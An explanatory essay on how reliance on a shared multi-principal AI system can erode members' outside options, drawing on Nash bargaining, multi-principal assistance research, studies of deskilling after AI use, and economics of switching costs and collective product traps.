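# Erosion of outside options through dependence on a shared AI system

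## What does a no-worse-off guarantee promise, and compared with what?

A shared AI system acts for several people or organisations at once and divides the benefits of its work among them. Examples include a purchasing agent that buys supplies for a group of hospitals and a scheduling and billing system that two clinics run in common. A clinic thinking about joining will want to know whether doing so can hurt it. The obvious reassurance is a *no-worse-off guarantee*, under which every member gets at least what it would have without the system.

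"Without the system" has no fixed meaning, though. A clinic that relies on the system for ten years may lose the staff who could do the work by hand, and its records may end up in a format no other software can read. Its *outside option*, the best it could get by leaving now, then gets worse. If the guarantee is measured against that option, the guarantee weakens by the same amount, even though no one has broken it.

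The system's *principals* are the people and organisations on whose behalf it acts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the word for individuals, companies or states that together obtain one agent, which may be a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI system. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) formalises this situation as a game in which one AI agent assists N people and cannot perfectly match everyone's preferences when those preferences differ. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating AI agents across organisations, also defines a principal as an entity on whose behalf an agent acts, but there each principal brings at least one agent of its own. Such a principal can presumably withdraw and keep its agent, whereas the principals of a shared system have only one agent between them.

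The *provider*, the company or body that owns and runs the system, has interests too. In a shared system, these can conflict with users' interests, and users' interests can conflict with one another. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Microsoft wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, most users wanted entertainment, and a group of pranksters wanted racist jokes.

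### The floor and the split

Write u_i for what principal i gets from the system, and d_i for what it would get without it. The guarantee is then the condition

u_i ≥ d_i for every principal i.

The value on the right side of the inequality is the *baseline*. Bargaining theorists call the inequality individual rationality. The survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) derives it from the fact that an agreement needs everyone's consent. Any party can block an agreement, so none will accept less than it would get by refusing.

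Suppose two clinics, Ash and Birch, each earn 40 a year on their own. With a shared system that pools their appointments, rosters and billing, they earn 120 together. If the baseline is d = (40, 40), any division from 40/80 to 80/40 satisfies the guarantee. It doesn't determine how the clinics should divide the surplus of 40 that cooperation creates.

The standard answer comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, measured each party's payoff from the point of "no cooperation" and asked what a reasonable solution would have to look like. It should leave no available agreement that both would prefer, and it should treat the parties alike when their situations are alike. The units in which each party's satisfaction happens to be expressed should make no difference. The last condition is less obvious: if the parties would settle on some agreement, and it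 then turns out that certain other agreements were never possible, they should stick with the one they had. (Kıbrıs notes that this condition is the controversial one, and that it prompted a rival rule.) Only one rule meets all of these conditions. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the *disagreement point*, the payoffs that they get if they do not agree. For the clinics the product is

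(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B), with u_A + u_B = 120.

Substitute 120 − u_A for u_B, set the derivative to zero, and Ash's share comes out as

u_A = (120 + d_A − d_B) / 2.

With d = (40, 40), this gives 60 each. In terms closer to Nash's remark about parties who can pay each other in money, each side gets its disagreement payoff of 40 plus an equal profit of 20.

So d sets the floor, since no clinic may fall below its own d_i, and also affects the split above it. Every unit by which Ash's alternative improves or worsens shifts half a unit between Ash and Birch, even if neither of them ever leaves. A system could therefore meet a guarantee that covers only the floor and still let the split drift.

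### A Pareto optimal system can break the guarantee

A designer might hope that an efficient system would automatically respect the floor. The usual standard of efficiency for a system with several principals is Pareto optimality, which a policy meets if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies a machine that two players build to act for both of them. He proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities, each computed from that player's own beliefs. When the players bargain over the machine, they are therefore bargaining over the weights.

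The weights don't reflect what each party could get without the system. In the clinics' case, with money as utility, if Ash's weight is 0.6 and Birch's is 0.4, the weighted sum is largest when Ash gets all 120 and Birch gets nothing. That division is Pareto optimal, but it leaves Birch 40 worse off than it would be alone. If the weights are equal, every division of the 120 scores the same, so 110/10 is as good as 60/60. Only divisions from 40/80 to 80/40 leave neither clinic worse off than it would be alone, and the formula does not favor them.

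Critch calls this issue "BATNA dominance", where BATNA stands for "best alternative to negotiated agreement". He lists it first among six open problems, ordered from the one he expects to be easiest to the one he expects to be hardest. Solving the second problem, how to aim the policy at one chosen pair of payoffs, would largely settle the first. He suggests adjusting the players' utility functions very slightly, so that the boundary of possible payoffs curves and each choice of weights picks out a single point. The fifth problem, which he expects to be harder, is honesty. A player has a reason to overstate her alternative, because the other side will then concede more to keep her in.

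In that paper, the alternative is what a player expects if the other declines to cooperate, and the players consider it when choosing the machine's policy. The model doesn't cover what happens to their alternatives after ten years of running the machine. But the date of the comparison matters even within the model. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that a robot will see a cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see green. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them and a whole cake 30. Both would prefer a policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if the robot sees red and to Bob if it sees green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it, compared with 20 from cutting the cake in half. Once the robot looks at the cake, one of them gets nothing. If each could have had half a cake elsewhere, the policy satisfies u_i ≥ d_i for both when they choose it, but no longer does for the one who gets nothing.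 A usable guarantee therefore has to state when it compares payoffs, as well as what it compares them with.

### Which world without the system?

A dispute on an online AI safety forum shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Davidad argues that plans for very powerful AI should come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens, meaning changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off. He proposes seeking a Nash bargaining solution whose disagreement point is a "random dictator policy", in which a lottery picks one person and the AI does what that person wants.

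A commenter objected that this baseline rewards malice. In the clinic example, if a fair coin would decide which clinic takes the whole 120 when they disagree, each clinic's disagreement payoff is 60 and the Nash split is 60/60. But if Birch would also inflict a loss of 100 on Ash after winning, then, counting money only, Ash's disagreement payoff drops to (120 − 100)/2 = 10, Birch's stays at 60, and the Nash split becomes 35/85. As promised, Ash is no worse off than under the lottery, but it earns 5 less than if the system had never existed. If Birch threatened a larger loss, Ash would concede more. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a longer post on the same forum, finds the same pattern in a related scheme, where delegates for all of humanity bargain as though a lottery would settle the vote. The worse the harm a group wants to do to others, the more the others must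 give up to prevent it.

Davidad answered that he had meant something narrower. The dictator would choose only among plans that leave everyone better off than they would be in a world with no superintelligence. This floor guarantees Ash at least 40, whatever Birch threatens. But *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* contends that the floor is too demanding for a large population, because anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for someone. If even one person prefers no AI to an AI that spares heretics, and the heretics prefer no AI to one that punishes them, no plan passes. Other participants doubted this, arguing that some plan can still improve things for everyone as long as the gains from agreement exceed people's wish to see each other do badly. The no-AI floor is easy to meet for two clinics that care about money, but it may not be for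 billions of people with moral views about one another, and the forum did not settle the question.

### Three baselines in time

Both of those baselines describe a world at a single moment, and dependence makes it matter which moment is chosen. Suppose that, some years later, Ash could earn only 10 by leaving, because its older staff have retired and its records fit no other software. Birch has kept its own methods in working order and could still earn 40, and the clinics still earn 120 together. Three different figures could now reasonably count as "what Ash would have without the system".

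| Baseline | What it measures | Ash's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The value of Ash's best alternative on the day it joined, kept fixed afterwards | 40 |
| Recomputed | The value of Ash's outside option, assessed afresh today | 10 |
| Never-joined | What Ash would have today if it had never joined | Unknown |

The frozen and never-joined baselines are easy to confuse. They are the same on the day of joining but differ later. If Ash had stayed independent, it might now earn 50 because the town has grown, or 25 because a large hospital has opened nearby. Only the never-joined baseline reflects such changes, but it describes a hypothetical clinic.

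With the recomputed baseline, the system keeps its promise to Ash as long as it pays Ash 10. That is the floor. A fresh Nash split would be kinder: with d = (10, 40) the surplus over disagreement is 70, each clinic takes half of it, and the result is 45/75. Ash has still lost 15 a year to Birch compared with the original 60/60, although the two clinics produce exactly as much as before and Birch has done nothing to bring the change about. (Economists speak of *hold-up* when a partner exploits such a weakness to extract better terms, and a system that recomputes the split every year passes each further decline straight on to Ash.)

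Freezing d as the guarantee's floor has a different effect from freezing it in the bargaining rule. Ash's 45 is above the frozen baseline of 40, so a guarantee that freezes only the floor permits the new split. Returning to 60/60 would require the bargaining rule itself to keep using d = (40, 40). The frozen floor starts to protect Ash when its bargaining power is low enough. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version of the Nash rule, in which each party's gain is raised to an exponent representing its bargaining power, and the exponents add up to 1. In the clinics' case, Ash then receives 10 + 70p, where p is its bargaining power. Ash gets 45 at p = 1/2, as before, but less than 40 once p falls below 3/7, and only 10 at p = 0.

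Economists have argued over whether an outside option belongs in the formula as the disagreement point. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call the practice naive. From their analysis of how the parties would bargain, they predict that an outside option affects the deal only if a party would otherwise take it, and they report an experiment in which this prediction did well against the conventional one. If they are right, and if the clinics would agree on 60/60 when ignoring their alternatives, then the fall of Ash's alternative from 40 to 10 changes nothing, because Ash would not have left at 40 either. This objection to the 45/75 figure applies only if 10 is what Ash would get by going elsewhere for good. If the system instead stops serving Ash during a dispute, and Ash gets only 10 until it ends, then 10 is Ash's payoff during disagreement and does belong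 in d. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, make the general point that bargaining by alternating offers leads to Nash's solution only when the modeller has chosen the proper disagreement point, and they distinguish parties who settle to avoid delay from parties who settle because talks may break down.

According to Kıbrıs, a bargaining rule can either describe what negotiators will do or prescribe a compromise, as an arbitrator would. If the rule is descriptive, d is a fact about the world, and using 40 when the true value is 10 is a mistake. A shared system that divides the benefits itself is closer to an arbitrator. Its designers can choose to keep using 40 or switch to 10, but they should justify either choice to the principals.

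Nash's original model gives little help with that choice, because it rules out the process that takes Ash from 40 to 10. The model covers only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Three years later, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where threats play a role. Erosion through use fits neither case comfortably, because Ash's alternative got worse even though Ash agreed to every step and nobody made a threat.

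### Leaving alone, or nobody has it

All three baselines also leave open whether the other principals still use the system. Either Ash leaves and everyone else stays, or nobody has the system, as in Davidad's comparison with a world without superintelligence.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose forty clinics in the region have joined, insurers have rebuilt their claims process around the system, and patients expect to book through it. If Ash leaves alone, insurers will no longer want its paperwork and patients will not be able to find it. If no clinic in the region had the system, insurers would still take paper and Ash might earn its old 40, perhaps after a rough year of relearning. Leaving alone can also be better for Ash than a world without the system. If the system lowers infection rates across the whole region, for example, Ash benefits even as an outsider.

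The first version suits bargaining because Ash can bring it about without asking anyone. Ash cannot switch the system off for forty other clinics, so it cannot credibly hold out for what it would earn in that world. The first version is weaker as a standard of fairness, because each clinic that joins can lower the value of staying outside for the rest. A clinic may join late only because the others' joining has already cut what it earns alone from 40 to 25. Guaranteeing that it will be no worse off than if it stayed out then means guaranteeing it 25. That guarantee can be met for every late joiner even if the system has left all of them poorer than they were before it arrived. Freezing the baseline on the day of joining does not help late joiners, because the loss has already happened by then.

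## Do people lose skills while they work with AI?

In the clinics' example, Ash's outside option fell from 40 to 10 partly because the people who could work without the system had retired. Staff who stay can also lose skills. A billing clerk who used to code insurance claims by hand may no longer be able to after years of leaving it to the system. This is *deskilling* in the strict sense, and it can leave a clinic worse off than on the day it joined, even if it keeps the same staff. A clerk hired later may never learn to code claims by hand. She has lost no skill, but the clinic's outside option falls when she replaces someone who could do it. A third clerk may still know how but give up quickly when the system is down, because she has grown used to instant answers. That hurts the clinic when it first leaves the system, but perhaps not a month later.

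Most experiments with AI concern learning and giving up. The best-known evidence that experienced people get worse comes from hospital medicine.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the tool was switched on. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. It excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the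 introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% before the AI tool arrived to 22.4% afterward, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They still did nearly half of their later examinations without AI. With AI, their detection rate was 25.3%, which was better than their unaided rate in the same months but no better than their unaided rate before the tool arrived.

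Some later papers make the study sound stronger than it is. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) states that colonoscopies were randomly assigned to AI or no AI in order to compare quality before and after exposure. But the random assignment began only once the tool was in place. Nobody randomised which doctors were exposed to AI, and the study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted it. It therefore compares the doctors with their own past performance, which corresponds to a frozen baseline. It has no estimate of how they would have performed in early 2022 if AI had never been introduced, which is the never-joined baseline.

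Other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor takes to draw the instrument back out. Zhou, a Stanford gastroenterologist, points out in a critique, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), that withdrawal time could matter a good deal.

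The later patients also included a higher share of men (45% against 38%), which should raise the detection rate, but had a lower median age (59 against 62), which should reduce it. After adjustment for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains.

With only 19 doctors, a few people can strongly affect the result. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The centre with the highest starting rate also fell the most, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by ordinary ones.

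*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) relays another objection, that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weak for the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy. The average fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is proportionally as large as the drop in the detection rate and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas did not fall (0.062 before, 0.063 after), but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

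The doctors' unaided results got worse after AI arrived, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skills. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such tools become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide alone. A lapse of attention might pass within weeks once doctors know they will no longer have AI, but the study did not test this.

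### New staff who never learn the work

Randomised trials have tested how AI affects people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested programmers on Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Anthropic, the AI company where the study was done, describes the participants as 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. Everyone had to build two features with Trio and knew that a quiz would follow. Some participants had an AI assistant and others did not.

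The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. Anthropic reports that this gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, likely because the programmers without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio and apparently learned from them, according to The Decoder. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who only had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been stronger learners to begin with.

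Nobody in this trial lost a skill, but the result suggests that a clinic's future staff may use the system competently for years and still be unable to work out why a claim failed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several other trials with similar results, including one by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. A GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but in later exams without it, its users scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, and its users showed no detectable deficit afterwards.

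The penalty for asking for help also seems to matter. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), people used clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that always correctly revealed the position of one object per request. A solved puzzle earned 1 point, and each request lost one group 0.1 points and another 0.18. The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed data from 124. Most of those excluded were inattentive or gave an account of their AI use that did not match the logs.

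All the groups got faster, so cheap help at most slowed learning. Between the first and last phases, the group without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help 1.66 and the group with cheap help 1.32. The evidence for a difference is thin, because the gap between cheap help and none was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level, and accuracy at the end was the same in all groups.

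People's performance while using AI also overstated how well they later did alone. This second finding matters more for measuring an outside option, because a clinic that judges its staff by their work with the AI system would overestimate how well it could manage without the system.

### Giving up when the help is gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people problems to solve with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed the AI without warning and gave them three more problems. A control group did the same problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay. The table shows how the two groups did on the last three problems.

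| Task | People analysed | Solved (AI / control) | Effect size d | Skipped (AI / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 of 354 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 of 667 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 of 201 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The original fractions experiment has a serious flaw. It excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying answers. In total, 43 of the 163 people in the control group were excluded and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The repeat experiment used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the exclusion rates were nearly equal (11.7% and 12.9%). The effect shrank by more than half, but it held even among people who had solved every pretest problem. Among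 them, the AI group later solved 78% of the problems and the control group 85%. But the difference in how often people skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and in each experiment the difference in skipping is about half the difference in solving. A good part of the apparent loss of ability could therefore be loss of patience, although some people who skipped would have failed anyway. The losses were concentrated among the 61% of AI users in the repeat experiment who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. As with Trio, people chose how to use the AI.

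People who earn a flat fee for fifteen minutes of fraction problems have little reason to persist. Clinic staff have more reason to, because the clinic needs its claims paid. The skipping rates are therefore probably a poor guide to how often clerks would give up at work.

### What a short session can show about years

Experiments like these can establish cause and effect, which the colonoscopy study could not. They also suggest that it matters whether people ask for answers or for hints. They can't show how much skill is left after ten years. The effect must level off or wear off between sessions, because if every quarter of an hour with AI took away another 0.2 standard deviations, a 40-hour week would take away an impossible 32. But a decline too slow to show up in an afternoon could be large after a decade. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and say they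 do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

The longer studies are weak. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. The researchers had no control group, and they say that six months is too short to determine where skills are heading or whether losses reverse. According to Fan, records of millions of conversations can't settle whether skills are eroding across a population, because they show what people do with AI but not what people can do without it. A trial lasting years would be hard to run, partly because some people refuse to work without AI, as the evaluation group METR found with software developers.

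### Skills that survive, and skills that grow

People had similar worries about earlier tools, and were often wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, where those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is a correlation, and people may stop using computers because their minds are failing. Some tools do seem to weaken skills. Habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. In aviation, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

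Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI could differ from calculators because it takes over composing thoughts as well as storing information and calculating. A shared AI system also differs in practice, because a clinic that leaves the system can keep its calculators but not the AI.

Some people are more capable after using AI than they were before. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. Because an outage briefly takes the assistant away, this is unusually direct evidence that an outside option can improve through use, though the improvement may not last after a permanent exit. Fan reports a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of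 that gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had the assistant explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains when it was taken away.

Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, many of whom also said they had learned new skills or done work they couldn't do before. These were self-reports. New abilities improve an outside option only if they remain when the AI is gone, and Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial with almost 1,000 consultants that gives reason to doubt that they do. Consultants with AI did better at unfamiliar data-science tasks than those without it, but did worse when answering technical questions about the skills involved.

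### How fast skills fade and return

If the colonoscopy result reflects real deskilling, a measurable loss can appear within about three months, even among doctors who still do half their work unaided. Budzyń and colleagues did not follow the doctors through a later period without AI, so nobody knows whether their detection rate recovered. People generally relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, as Hermann Ebbinghaus found in his memory experiments of the 1880s, but it is unclear how far this applies to clinical work.

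*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models how quickly workers gain and lose skill. Workers move up a skill level at a rate λ, which rises with their effort, and drop a level at a fixed rate μ. In this model, AI help makes effort less worthwhile, so workers put in less and λ falls. With only two levels, the share of skilled workers settles at λ/(λ + μ) and approaches that value at the rate λ + μ.

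Suppose μ is 0.2 a year, and λ is 0.8 without AI and 0.05 with it. In the long run, 80% of workers are skilled without AI and 20% with it. Once workers have AI, the first half of the decline takes almost three years. If they then lose access to it, the first half of the recovery takes about eight months, because they are practising again. These numbers are invented, but in the two-level version recovery is always faster than loss if people return to their old level of effort. The skipping in the experiments by Liu and colleagues is one reason to think they might not do so at once.

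Recovery time matters because leaving affects Ash's earnings for many years. Suppose Ash's alternative fell from 40 to 10 only because Ash's skills faded, and that after leaving, Ash would earn 10 a year until the skills return and 40 a year from then on. If recovery takes R years, Ash's average over the next ten years is 40 − 3R, ignoring interest. The last column shows the result of the Nash formula with that average as Ash's alternative and Birch's alternative still at 40.

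| Recovery time | Ash's average outside option | Ash's share of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37 | 58.5 |
| 5 years | 25 | 52.5 |
| No recovery within 10 years | 10 | 45 |

The same loss of skill lowers Ash's share of the split by 1.5 a year if Ash can relearn within a year, and by 15 if it can't relearn at all. Retirements move Ash towards the lower rows. If the people who knew the work are gone and their successors never learned it, R is the time needed to train someone from scratch, which requires someone who can still teach the work. A clinic that can't pay its bills during the year at 10 may not manage even a short recovery.

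## What makes leaving a shared system costly?

A clinic can keep every skill it had when it joined a shared system and still find it expensive to leave. Suppose Ash wants to run its own appointments and billing again. It must move ten years of patient and claims histories into software that may store them differently, and rebuild its data links with insurers, laboratories and pharmacies. Its clerks can still code a claim by hand, but they have to learn new screens and routines. The contract may charge a fee for leaving early. The firm that maintained Ash's old booking software may have closed, and the bookkeeper who came in twice a week may now work for someone else.

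Economists call these expenses *switching costs*. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, say that a buyer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to repeat that investment for a new seller. They distinguish the cost of learning from the cost of the move itself. Once Ash has learned a rival's software, it can go back and forth without learning it again, but it must pay to transfer its records each time. An exit fee discourages Ash from leaving just as much, but it is not a loss to society as a whole because the provider receives the money.

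Estimates of switching costs in other industries vary widely. Farrell and Klemperer cite one study that put the cost at about 4% of the loan for Norwegian bank customers, and another that put it at 0 to 11% of the average balance for Finnish bank accounts. They warn that such studies assume buyers ignore how today's choice will affect them later.

Suppose leaving would cost Ash 60: 16 for moving records, 20 for rebuilding links, 9 for retraining and 15 for the exit fee. If Ash could then earn its old 40 a year, its outside option would average 34 a year over the next ten years, and its Nash share of the 120 would be 57. If Ash's owner plans to retire in three years, the 60 would be spread over only those three years, so the outside option would average 20 a year and the share would be 50.

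If the people who made the old methods work have left, Ash may have to move to another provider even though it would rather be independent. Its outside option then depends on what providers charge.

### Bargains first, high prices later

Providers take switching costs into account when they set prices. Klemperer (1987) found in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* that the prospect of later profits makes firms compete hard for customers while a market is young. Farrell and Klemperer's simplest version of the argument has two periods, two identical providers and one customer. Serving the customer costs a provider c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching providers costs the customer s. The providers cannot commit to a second-period price.

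It is easiest to start with the second period. The rival can't charge less than c₂ without losing money, so a customer who moved would pay c₂ + s in total. The current provider can charge just under c₂ + s and keep the customer. In the first period, both providers can see that whoever wins the customer will later make a profit of s. Each is therefore willing to lose up to s to win, and competition pushes the first price down to c₁ − s. Over both periods the customer pays

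(c₁ − s) + (c₂ + s) = c₁ + c₂,

which is what it would have paid if switching were free. The customer doesn't even have to see the higher price coming, as long as the providers do.

If service costs 50 a year and switching costs 20, a clinic pays 30 in the first year and 70 in the second, which is exactly what leaving would cost it in that second year. An auditor who checked the no-worse-off guarantee that year, using the clinic's outside option as the baseline, would find that it only just holds. Over the two years, though, the clinic pays a fair price, because its total of 100 equals the cost of the service.

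A model with only two periods exaggerates the later price. Farrell and Klemperer also describe a market that new providers can enter every year. If 90% of customers stay from one year to the next, and interest is ignored, a new customer pays 32 and an existing one pays 52. The existing customer's price is only 2 above the provider's costs, because the provider can't charge more than a newcomer's price of 32 plus the switching cost of 20. Customers stay for an average of nine more years after the first, so the yearly surcharge of 2 repays the initial discount of 18.

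The early discount can also be too small. The table uses the two-year case again and assumes the clinic values the service enough to pay every price shown.

| Situation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is free | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Switching costs 20 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Switching costs 20, and providers spend half the discount on marketing | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Switching costs 70, and the price cannot go below zero | 0 | 120 | 120 |
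| Providers expect a switching cost of 20, and it turns out to be 40 | 30 | 90 | 120 |

Marketing leaves the clinic 10 worse off while the provider still makes no profit. When switching costs 70, providers could return all of the later profit only by paying clinics 20 to join. Farrell and Klemperer point out that very low introductory prices can attract customers who leave as soon as the offer ends, so providers may not pay that much.

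The last row matters most for a system its members will use for a decade, because nobody knows at the start how hard it will be to leave. The error can also favour the clinic. If providers expect a switching cost of 40 and it turns out to be 20, they charge 10 and then 70, and the clinic pays only 80. But providers largely decide how the system stores records and connects to other software, so they are probably less likely than the clinic to misjudge the switching cost.

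The discount may also shrink if a provider has to charge old and new customers the same price. *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992) studies two firms in a market where new customers arrive and some old ones leave each period. It finds that prices and profits are higher than they would be without switching costs. A firm with many locked-in customers loses a lot by cutting its price for everyone, so it competes less for newcomers, which lets its rival charge more too.

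*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) reports that switching costs raise profits in most models, but that special assumptions about customers can reverse this result and that there is little convincing evidence from real markets. A contract that fixes future prices would not fully protect a clinic, because the provider could let quality fall, for example by answering support calls more slowly.

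### When everyone else stays

The cost of leaving can depend on the other clinics as well as on Ash and its providers. A product has *network effects* if each user gains more from it as more people use it, as with a telephone network. When users join one after another, early choices constrain later ones, which Farrell and Klemperer describe as "collective switching costs". Other people's use can also make things worse for those who don't use the product, as when insurers stop accepting paper claims.

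Suppose a region has forty-one clinics. Each earns 28 + n/10 a year with the system and 40 − n/2 without it, where n is the number of other clinics that use the system.

| Other clinics using the system | Earnings with it | Earnings without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 40 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 32 | 20 |

If nobody uses the system, no clinic wants to be the first. Once more than twenty others use it, every clinic is better off joining. When all forty-one have joined, each earns 32 and would earn only 20 if it left on its own, so they all stay. Yet each would earn 40 if none of them had the system. A guarantee that each clinic earns at least what it would by leaving on its own is therefore met by a margin of 12, even though each earns 8 less than it would if no clinic had the system.

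Farrell and Klemperer give a reason to doubt that such traps would form. If clinics decide one after another, and each can predict how all the later ones will respond, they should avoid an outcome that is worse for everyone. But the first clinic would have to predict forty decisions correctly. A provider could also pay the first few clinics to join. The first would need just over 12 a year to offset its losses, and later ones would need less. Even if competition makes providers pass their future profits on to customers, the early clinics may get the money while the later ones pay the higher prices.

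### Students who would pay to shut down TikTok

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) tested whether a popular product can trap its users in this way. In an experiment, the researchers asked more than 1,000 US college students about being paid to quit TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The questions involved real money, because the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept it.

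They first asked how much a student would want for quitting while everyone else carried on. Then they asked how much the student would want if all the other participants at the university were also asked to quit for money. Finally, they asked about a shutdown covering all participants, including the student, and let students say whether they would want payment for it or would pay to make it happen. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for users of each platform:

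| Choice | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted for quitting when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would themselves pay for a shutdown covering everyone | $24 | $6 |

On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to give up the app alone but would have paid $24 to have it shut down for everyone. Among people who did not use TikTok, 83% were willing to pay something for the shutdown, which suggests that other people's use was hurting them. Users who wished a platform did not exist most often said they stayed because they feared missing out.

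The result is weaker for Instagram, where 46% of users placed a negative value on the platform's existence, compared with 60% for TikTok. When students were asked a simpler question, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, which fits poorly with the 60% figure. Some may want a month's break from TikTok without wanting it to disappear permanently.

Students might also have paid because they dislike technology companies or think other people spend too long on their phones. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps. Users still placed a large positive value on those apps, even when everyone would have lost them.

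It is less clear how seriously students took the shutdown. The researchers promised to carry it out only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. But students who thought the shutdown more likely valued the platforms' existence even less, so doubt about it probably led the study to underestimate the trap.

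College students are unusually active on social media, and people would hardly join a billing system for fear of missing out, but firms might adopt AI to keep up with competitors. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, a study by Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues of about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, found a similar pattern in education. Parents offered over 60% more for a teenager's three-month AI subscription when they believed 80% of other teenagers used AI than when they believed 20% did. Information about possible harm to skills hardly changed what they would pay, but it made them much more likely to support restrictions in schools. Many of these parents seem to want limits on a product they would still buy for their own child, though the study doesn't show that they would prefer a world without AI.

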